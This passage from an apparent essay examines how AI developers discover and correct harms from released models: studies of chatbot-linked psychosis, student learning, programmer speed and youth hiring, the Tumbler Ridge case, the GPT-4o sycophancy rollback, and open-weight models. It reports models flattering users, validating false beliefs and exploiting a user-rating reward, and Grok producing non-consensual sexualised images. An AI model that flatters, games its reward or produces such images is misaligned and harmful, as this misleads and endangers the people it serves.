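In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed the delusions of people prone to psychosis. There was little evidence of this at the time, and the public reports of cases that followed came mainly from families. In May 2025 *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing spiritual truths to them, after one woman's post on Reddit drew similar stories from others. *The New York Times* published more cases in June, and that summer Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said he had seen 12 patients in hospital that year with psychosis linked to AI.

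OpenAI already had reason for concern after withdrawing its overly flattering GPT-4o update in April, but it did not publish an estimate of how many people might be affected until October. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, this would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

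These figures show how often people in distress use ChatGPT, not how often it makes them worse. Some people in any large population have psychosis, and a person could show signs of it while ChatGPT was sensibly advising them to see a doctor. Clinicians' reports describe people who became seriously ill after using a chatbot, but don't show how many others used one in the same way and stayed well. Anthropic's disempowerment study, which later found Claude confirming false beliefs, is better evidence that chatbots contribute to people getting worse.

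OpenAI could measure how the model replied to such people, and it found serious faults. It wrote more than 1,000 test conversations about mental health, on which its then current GPT-5 model scored 27% for compliance with the behaviour the company wanted. After an update made with advice from more than 170 clinicians, the score was 92%. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to go wrong, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

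With that update, OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* introduced new sets of tests for emotional reliance and for delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI said it would add both to its standard safety testing for future models. It had reported signs of emotional reliance among its own testers 14 months earlier, but in the meantime its standard tests did not require anyone to check new models for it.

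### Students and programmers

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania were the first to show in a large trial that a chatbot could make students look better while they learned less. Their study, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2024), included nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that had been given teachers' advice and offered hints, and some with only their books and notes.

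The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice scores by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes, but they did not think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the book group.

Other trials have found large benefits. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics class at Harvard. Each of the 194 students took one lesson in each format, and they learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The researchers tested them immediately afterwards, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered a month later. The result is largely compatible with the Turkish trial, where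 the harm came from a chatbot that would give students the answer. Mondal and Bhardwaj's review includes several cases like the Turkish one.

OpenAI knew that students used ChatGPT, and in August 2023 it published a guide for teachers. In July 2025, a year after the Turkish results appeared, it added a study mode that asks questions and gives hints. Students can turn it off whenever they want the answer.

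Programmers have been no better than the Turkish students at judging the effect on themselves. In *Expectation vs. Experience* (2022), Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman gave 24 people programming tasks with and without Copilot, a code-suggestion assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Most preferred working with Copilot, although it did not reliably save them time. The study came about ten months after GitHub released a preview of the product. GitHub and Microsoft ran a larger trial, in which 95 freelancers each wrote the same small web server, and those with Copilot finished 56% faster. So the maker did study this effect, though it chose a short, self-contained task that suited the product.

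METR, the non-profit that later studied Claude Code with Anthropic's data, tested more realistic work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. Beforehand they expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

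METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the result had probably reversed. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought the true improvement was larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had withheld some tasks from the study that they did not want to do without AI. This would have removed the tasks where AI helped most. The models have improved a great deal since the first trial, so it is now a poor guide to how much AI helps, but it is still good evidence that people who use a tool all day can be wrong about whether it saves them time.

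### Jobs for young workers

Economists needed records from employers to see an effect on hiring, because a chatbot's logs don't show who failed to get a job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They published their first results in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release. After allowing for changes that affected each firm as a whole, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

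Developers had supplied part of the method. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, had estimated how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up. The economists used those estimates to decide which jobs were exposed, and used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate jobs in which people mostly hand over whole tasks from those in which they work alongside the model. The falls were concentrated in the jobs where people mostly hand over whole tasks. OpenAI had published its estimates of exposure more than two years earlier, but the economists needed a payroll company's records to find out what had happened in the exposed jobs.

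Other economists doubt that AI is responsible, or that the effect is large. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found no effect on pay or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than about 1%. But the data ended in 2024, and an average across workers of all ages could hide a loss among young people looking for their first job. In March 2026 two economists at Anthropic reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the American workers most exposed to AI, but they did find tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. This hiring evidence is weaker than the payroll result but agrees with it.

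### Criminal misuse

Developers are better placed to find misuse than other effects, yet an outside company was quick to report it. On 6 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release, the security firm Check Point reported that its researchers had read underground forums where criminals were sharing malicious software that they said ChatGPT had helped them write. OpenAI had expected misuse and had rules against it, but it did not publish its first detailed report on state-linked hackers until February 2024, when it and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

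Since then the companies have become the main source. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims received ransom demands but would have had no way of knowing that one person with an AI agent was behind all of them, so Anthropic knew more than they did about the technology's part in the harm. It closed the accounts and built a new classifier to detect similar attacks.

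### When a company has flagged the user

In two cases, the developer's systems reportedly detected danger in a particular person's conversations before somebody died. In one, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents' lawsuit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use.

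On the day his parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which conceded that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations and listed long conversations as a weakness. That admission concerns the model's replies and does not confirm the family's claim about the flags. OpenAI also said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. There are also practical reasons for caution. According to OpenAI, 0.15% of active users have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Any company would need far more staff than it now employs for the purpose to read and respond to all of those conversations, and many users might stop confiding in ChatGPT if OpenAI called the police.

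Fewer of the facts are disputed in the second case. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, and the company had suspended her account in June 2025. OpenAI did not tell the police then. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that, according to the company, her use of ChatGPT had not met its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026).

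The shooter also had a second ChatGPT account. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary, the company found it only after the police had released her name. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account* reports that O'Leary also said OpenAI would now report the first account to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to the German broadcaster DW.

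What happened inside the company is less certain. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do, and that some saw signs of real violence. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges, based on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, that members of the safety team recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them.

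The province also says that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is harder to establish, since police had already visited the family's home over concerns about her mental health. A warning eight months before the attack might have led to another visit or to nothing. The provincial attorney general complained that the company would not give the government her conversations, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. Those conversations would help to show how specific the warning signs were. In November, Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quoted ChatGPT as telling her, "You can still be twisted." If that is typical of its replies, OpenAI needed to examine a fault in its model as well as remove a dangerous customer.

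Neither case fits the idea that distance from users keeps makers ignorant. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's software flagged the user, and its staff considered what to do and closed her account. The decision about whether to warn anyone outside the company depended on a threshold that OpenAI had set for itself and now considers too high. This supports the responsibility reading of Winner better than the knowledge reading, whether or not the court accepts the province's claim that the leaders overruled their staff.

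### The discoverers compared

The delays in this table run from ChatGPT's release unless it names another product.

| Effect | First reported by | Method | Delay | What the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | OpenAI, for GPT-4o | Observing testers | 3 months after GPT-4o | Saw signs in testing | Studied it with MIT; added standard tests in October 2025 |
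| Delusional beliefs | Østergaard (prediction); families, through *Rolling Stone* (cases) | Clinical reasoning; interviews | 9 months; 29 months | Had withdrawn an overly flattering update | Estimated numbers, retrained the model and added tests |
| Weaker learning | Bastani and colleagues | Randomised trial with an unaided exam | 20 months | Knew students used ChatGPT | Added an optional study mode |
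| Programmers' speed | Vaithilingam and colleagues | Timed tasks | 10 months after Copilot's preview | Had usage data | GitHub and Microsoft ran their own trial |
| Fewer jobs for the young (disputed) | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records | 33 months | Had forecast which jobs were exposed | Published usage data; Anthropic later studied employment |
| Criminal misuse | Check Point | Reading criminal forums | 5 weeks | Expected it | Closed accounts and published threat reports |

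## Can a developer change or withdraw a released model?

The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user within hours, whereas Merck could stop selling Vioxx but could not alter the tablets people already had. This weakens Winner's comparison of new technology to a contract that people read only after signing, because the terms can still be changed. But the company makes the changes, and by then people may have arranged their lives around the old version.

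### How developers change a hosted model

The quickest way for a developer to change a released model is to edit its system prompt, the instructions inserted before the user's first message. Users usually don't see this text, which the developer might use to make the model keep answers short or point out mistakes. An engineer can edit it in minutes, and the new wording then applies to everyone. Editing it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model keeps the tendencies it acquired in training, which the instructions can counteract but not remove.

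A developer can also add a filter, a second program that blocks certain requests or replies or sends them to a different model. OpenAI announced such a system for ChatGPT in September 2025. The head of ChatGPT confirmed that a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic could switch to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Filters take longer to add than a new prompt because someone has to build and test them, and they sometimes interfere with harmless conversations.

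Retraining changes the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual process for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model already trained on a large body of text and train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the system scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, known as reward signals, measure things like whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one update. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year.

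To replace a model, the developer sends users' messages to a different set of parameters. A rollback is a replacement with an older set, so the developer must have kept that set and have enough computers to run it for everyone. Businesses that build on a model often want it to stay the same, so OpenAI also offers dated versions, called snapshots, through its API, and these do not change when OpenAI repairs ChatGPT.

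### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented correction of a released model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

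A made-up example shows how adjustments that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w
flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w.

The frank answer scores higher as long as w, the weight on users' ratings, is below 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose three adjustments each shift 15% of the weight from the main signal to users' ratings. Any two of them bring w to 30%, and the frank answer still scores higher, but all three bring it to 45%, and training begins to favour flattery.

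Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, thinks OpenAI probably trained a program to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that this reward was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to raise. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. If Schulman is right, some separation between the user and the judge makes feedback more accurate, whereas the encyclopedia's claim about separation would suggest the opposite.

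OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. It did well on standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

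None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users were soon posting examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise online, and by Sunday OpenAI could see from usage and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about three and a half days by Lambert's count. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy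 in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week.

This is good evidence against the knowledge reading of Winner, at least for faults in a model's replies. Merck sold Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it, whereas OpenAI learned of its mistake and reversed it within a week. But sycophancy on this scale was easy to see, and anyone could post a screenshot. OpenAI had also been in close contact with its users before the release, through the ratings and the A/B test, and both had misled it. The ratings had also helped cause the fault, because people often approve of answers that mislead them.

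The case better supports the attention reading. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests mostly checked for misuse, much as the conventional view Winner describes would suggest. Its staff were studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the decision to release a model. Only a bad release drew the company's attention to an effect of the tool itself. OpenAI wrote afterwards that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

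### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and let some volunteers try new models early. It had not announced the April update because it expected few people to notice. It said it would now announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

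OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. GPT-5's safety report of August 2025, cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), describes a new reward signal aimed at sycophancy. In early measurements, OpenAI found that sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on an October update to two models it had already released. That report includes tests on mental health and on cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also lists mental health tests with simulated users, which can reveal faults that a single question would miss.

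Even so, sycophancy remains common. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models with a program that played a user pressing for a particular answer over five messages. In one example, a user worried about a performance review wants the chatbot to justify manipulating data from an A/B test. Another model judged the conversations. The failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About 94% of the failures the judge cited came after the model's first reply.

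The researchers designed the conversations to be difficult, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. If a trial model failed only one of two versions of a scenario, they kept the version it failed. But the experiment is still a useful test of how much a developer can change with instructions alone. A prompt telling models to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate to 3% and Gemini's to 7%.

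The same prompt made most of the models colder. In 110 other conversations, the researchers checked whether models acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances and respected their choices. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have considered the prompt a great success, much as the April update had passed OpenAI's tests. Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote a prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth. In the four models they tried, it reduced sycophancy by about half or more without making the models colder. However, they had tuned it on their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere.

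Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this tendency has shown no significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's rollback thus removed an extreme case of a fault that models from all 17 companies share.

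How much harm the ordinary level does is uncertain. In the same study, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The researchers measured whether the chatbot drove people with opposite leanings further apart:

(change among those leaning up) − (change among those leaning down) = −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216 standard deviations.

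The negative result means the two groups moved closer together, even though the chatbot gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it no longer brought the groups significantly closer, and participants found it slightly less useful.

They suggest that people learn to discount the usual amount of flattery and still benefit from the information that comes with it. If so, a sudden increase like the one in April 2025 is more dangerous than a steady tendency, because users have had no time to adjust. But the decisions came from economics experiments, so the result may not apply to someone asking whether to leave a marriage. It also can't show how flattery affects people who already believe something false about their own lives.

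### When users want the old model back

Corrections can also upset people who liked the earlier model. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Wu points out that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. The company therefore brought back a model that it considered worse for some of the people who wanted it.

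Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a "partner" in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Others objected less to the new model than to having no choice. The posts document what some users lost, but they can't be used to estimate how common such losses were, because they came from only 381 accounts, all writing in English under the protesters' hashtag.

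OpenAI (2026) said that complaints from the protest had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. These changes may conflict with the work on sycophancy. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* paper which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

With the new models in place, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people. The share among paying customers must have been higher, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. Users who moved to GPT-5.1 lost it on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In November 2026 users protested again, this time about the end of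 GPT-5.6. Some called its replacement inferior, as Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*.

Developers seldom destroy a model when they withdraw it. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, describes models that keep running after they disappear from an app, and at least one company that stores its old models. GPT-4o stayed in the API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns website owners that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from the API on 14 January 2027, and that their sites' plug-ins may depend on them. Some of these owners may not know which model they are using, and could learn of its retirement only when their website breaks.

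The fixed version of a model in the API is not always the one people remember. OpenAI kept improving GPT-4o in ChatGPT during 2025, but Wu found that its last dated snapshot was from November 2024. OpenAI offered the later version through the API under a name that always pointed to the latest update, then removed it on 17 February 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun to build their own imitations, so withdrawing the model could not make people give up the kind of conversation they were used to.

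### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores the earlier model, but it does not undo what people did in the meantime. Suppose that on Saturday 26 April 2025 someone told ChatGPT about a plan to resign and start a business, and got a reply calling it brilliant. If that person resigned on Monday morning, they were still out of work when the old model returned on Tuesday. OpenAI could change ChatGPT's reply to the next person with such a plan, but it has no routine way to find those who had already acted on the bad advice, or to tell them that the model had been faulty.

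Some personal effects may fade once people stop using a chatbot, or use a better one. In the experiment by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, for example, Americans who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. Changes in institutions are harder to reverse, because other people have adjusted to them. If an employer stops hiring trainees because AI can do their work, the people it turned away find other careers, and the senior staff who would have taught them retire. Withdrawing the model a few years later would not bring back either group. The car had a similar effect on country churches, and a recall by Ford could not have restored their congregations.

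A model is also likely to become harder to withdraw the longer people depend on it. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma, the problem that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what its effects will be. OpenAI reversed the April update less than a week after releasing it, but needed two attempts to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT because people had by then formed working habits around it and grown attached to it.

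### A fault that stayed in public view

A company that can correct its model may also be slow to do so. In late December 2025 the social network X, which then belonged to xAI, added a button that let people edit any picture on the site with Grok, xAI's model. Users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. By 2 January 2026 journalists were reporting on these pictures, including sexualised ones of children.

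X could have switched the feature off. On 9 January it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, though they remained free in the separate Grok app. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still sometimes make such images even when they told it that the people shown had not consented.

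Lack of knowledge cannot explain this delay, because the pictures were on the company's own site. Twelve days passed between the early news reports and the broader restriction, whereas OpenAI began to roll back its update three days after releasing it. One difference is that the flattering GPT-4o annoyed OpenAI's customers, while Grok mostly harmed people who weren't using it, and many of its users got what they asked for. User ratings would probably have counted in the feature's favour. The restrictions also did not remove copies of the pictures that people had already saved.

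### Models that nobody can recall

If xAI had let people download the image model, it could not have imposed even a late restriction on their copies. A developer that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it. People can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further on their own data. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The claim about retraction is true almost by definition once people have made copies.

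Participants also pointed out that people can adapt models to produce images of child sexual abuse, and said many organisations were not watching for this. Papers reviewed by Rao and colleagues add that no central body may be able to monitor how an open model is used. A developer could try to track what other companies build with the model, but this takes continuing work, and the developer may earn nothing from those companies to pay for it.

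Major companies continue to release capable models with open weights. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026 (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese models such as Kimi (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

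A little control remains because such models are so large. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary hard drive, but just holding the model in memory would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can shrink the model several times over, but not enough to run it on a home computer. Most people will therefore use a copy hosted by a company, which can change the model's instructions or withdraw it. But each host decides for itself, and a well-funded group that wants to keep the faulty version can run its own copy.

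The strongest argument for open release is that outsiders can study the model without the developer's permission. Rao and colleagues quote one paper's view that rigorous evaluation requires access to a model's internal workings, which an API does not normally give. Open models also stay available. Pulipaka and colleagues used open-weight models to play the user and judge the replies, so that anyone could repeat the test with the same software. Conlon and Schwardmann relied on a hosted Claude model to grade answers, and when Anthropic retired it, they had to grade the later models with its successor. Wu used GPT-4o mini to classify 61,846 posts about keeping GPT-4o, and nobody will be able to repeat that work through OpenAI's API after January.

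Open weights also give control to the people who run them. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a business can go on using a model that suits it after the developer stops supporting it. No company can switch the model in the middle of a conversation. A downloaded model gives users with enough money and skill some of the control that Winner thought people lacked.

Supporters of GPT-4o have asked for this control. In October 2026, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models without the training data or methods, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run GPT-4o, and people who depend on it would not lose it again.

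OpenAI would then have no way to correct or withdraw a model that it had already judged unhealthy for some users. The model's supporters might reasonably accept that risk for themselves. But running a model locally gives control only to the person who runs it, not to other people the model affects. A woman whose photograph someone has altered with Grok can at least complain to X, and a government can threaten to block the site. If whoever altered it had used a downloaded model instead, she might still get the picture taken down, but no company could stop that copy of the model from making another.

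## Do developers study and publish effects, and must they?

A developer can only correct an effect that somebody has noticed, and for most effects no law requires anyone to look. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ researchers to study how their models affect users and work, and publish some of the results. The companies decide what these researchers study and which results to publish. The legal duties that apply after release mostly concern deaths, cyberattacks and other disasters.

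### The researchers inside

At Anthropic, a Societal Impacts team, which developed Clio, and a group of economists do most of this work. In December 2025 the technology site The Verge reported that the Societal Impacts team had nine members, in a company of more than 2,000. Three months later Anthropic combined both groups with the staff who test its models for dangerous abilities to form the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark.

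Anthropic's staff have published findings that must have been unwelcome to the company. Its economists reported tentative signs that companies were hiring fewer young people, and Sharma and colleagues described Claude confirming people's fears of surveillance. Sharma resigned in February 2026, soon after that study appeared. His public letter did not accuse Anthropic of suppressing research, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions.

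OpenAI has moved this work between teams. Miles Brundage, who led its AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. The team had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very powerful AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding it and moving its staff to other teams. The team's economic researchers moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist.

A dispute over their independence became public a year later. Four people told *Wired* anonymously that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to the *Wired* report quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, a co-author of OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, was one of those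 who left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo reports that he has since joined METR, the non-profit that tested whether AI speeds up programmers.

OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. *Wired* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that a company putting AI into the world was expected to take charge of the outcomes as well as study them. That aim is respectable and close to what Winner asked of makers, but it is a poor reason to publish less, because outsiders can't judge a company's solution to a problem it hasn't described.

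Settling the matter would require knowing what, if anything, OpenAI chose not to publish. The company has released uncomfortable figures, such as those on users with signs of psychosis, but the complaint was about jobs. In April 2026 OpenAI presented its research on AI use at a public event with academics from Wharton and UCLA. The host introduced the subject partly as how AI "may already be improving how we work, learn, and navigate everyday life".

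Selective publication can mislead even when every published study is honest. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and its developer runs many small trials whose estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. If the developer publishes only the favourable half, the average published benefit will be

0.1 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.08 standard deviations.

That is nearly as large as the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI for two weeks. Medical researchers register trials before they start, so that others can see when a result is missing. AI companies have no obligation to register studies of their users.

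### Thirteen providers compared

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, has compared what developers disclose about foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can build products on. Its staff reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026). *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) lists the 13 providers covered, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not xAI, the company behind Grok.

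The reviewers rated the progress of the leading companies and the rest separately on four practices: sharing information about use, enabling and sharing research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy breaches, and sharing user feedback. The leaders had made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three. The rest had made limited progress on incident reporting and moderate progress on research and feedback. Their rating for usage information is unclear because it appears as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

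The reviewers concluded that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Both conclusions are plausible. A year earlier, Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* found that companies with closed models shared little usage data, apart from Anthropic's early reports. OpenAI has since launched Signals. But providers still often overlook broader harms to users and society when they report incidents, and they put more effort into collecting feedback on security flaws than on other dangers. They do report images of child sexual abuse, but the extent of most other misuse remains unknown.

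The review's categories are narrower than the word "impact" suggests. In the 2025 report, Pratt and Tanjaya listed three kinds of indicator for research on society: labour, the environment, and synthetic content such as AI-made pictures. A company could do well on all three without asking whether its users had become lonelier or worse at mathematics. Pratt and Tanjaya also warned that it may not be possible to trace a change in society to a particular model. That is a fair reason to track general trends, but it doesn't settle what any one company should do about them.

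Incident reports reveal little about how common AI harms are. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the number of reported AI incidents in 2025 at 362, a record. OpenAI estimated that more than half a million ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week of that year. The incident count cannot show how many of those users the chatbot had harmed.

### What an index counts as impact

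In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what each discloses about its main model. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each.

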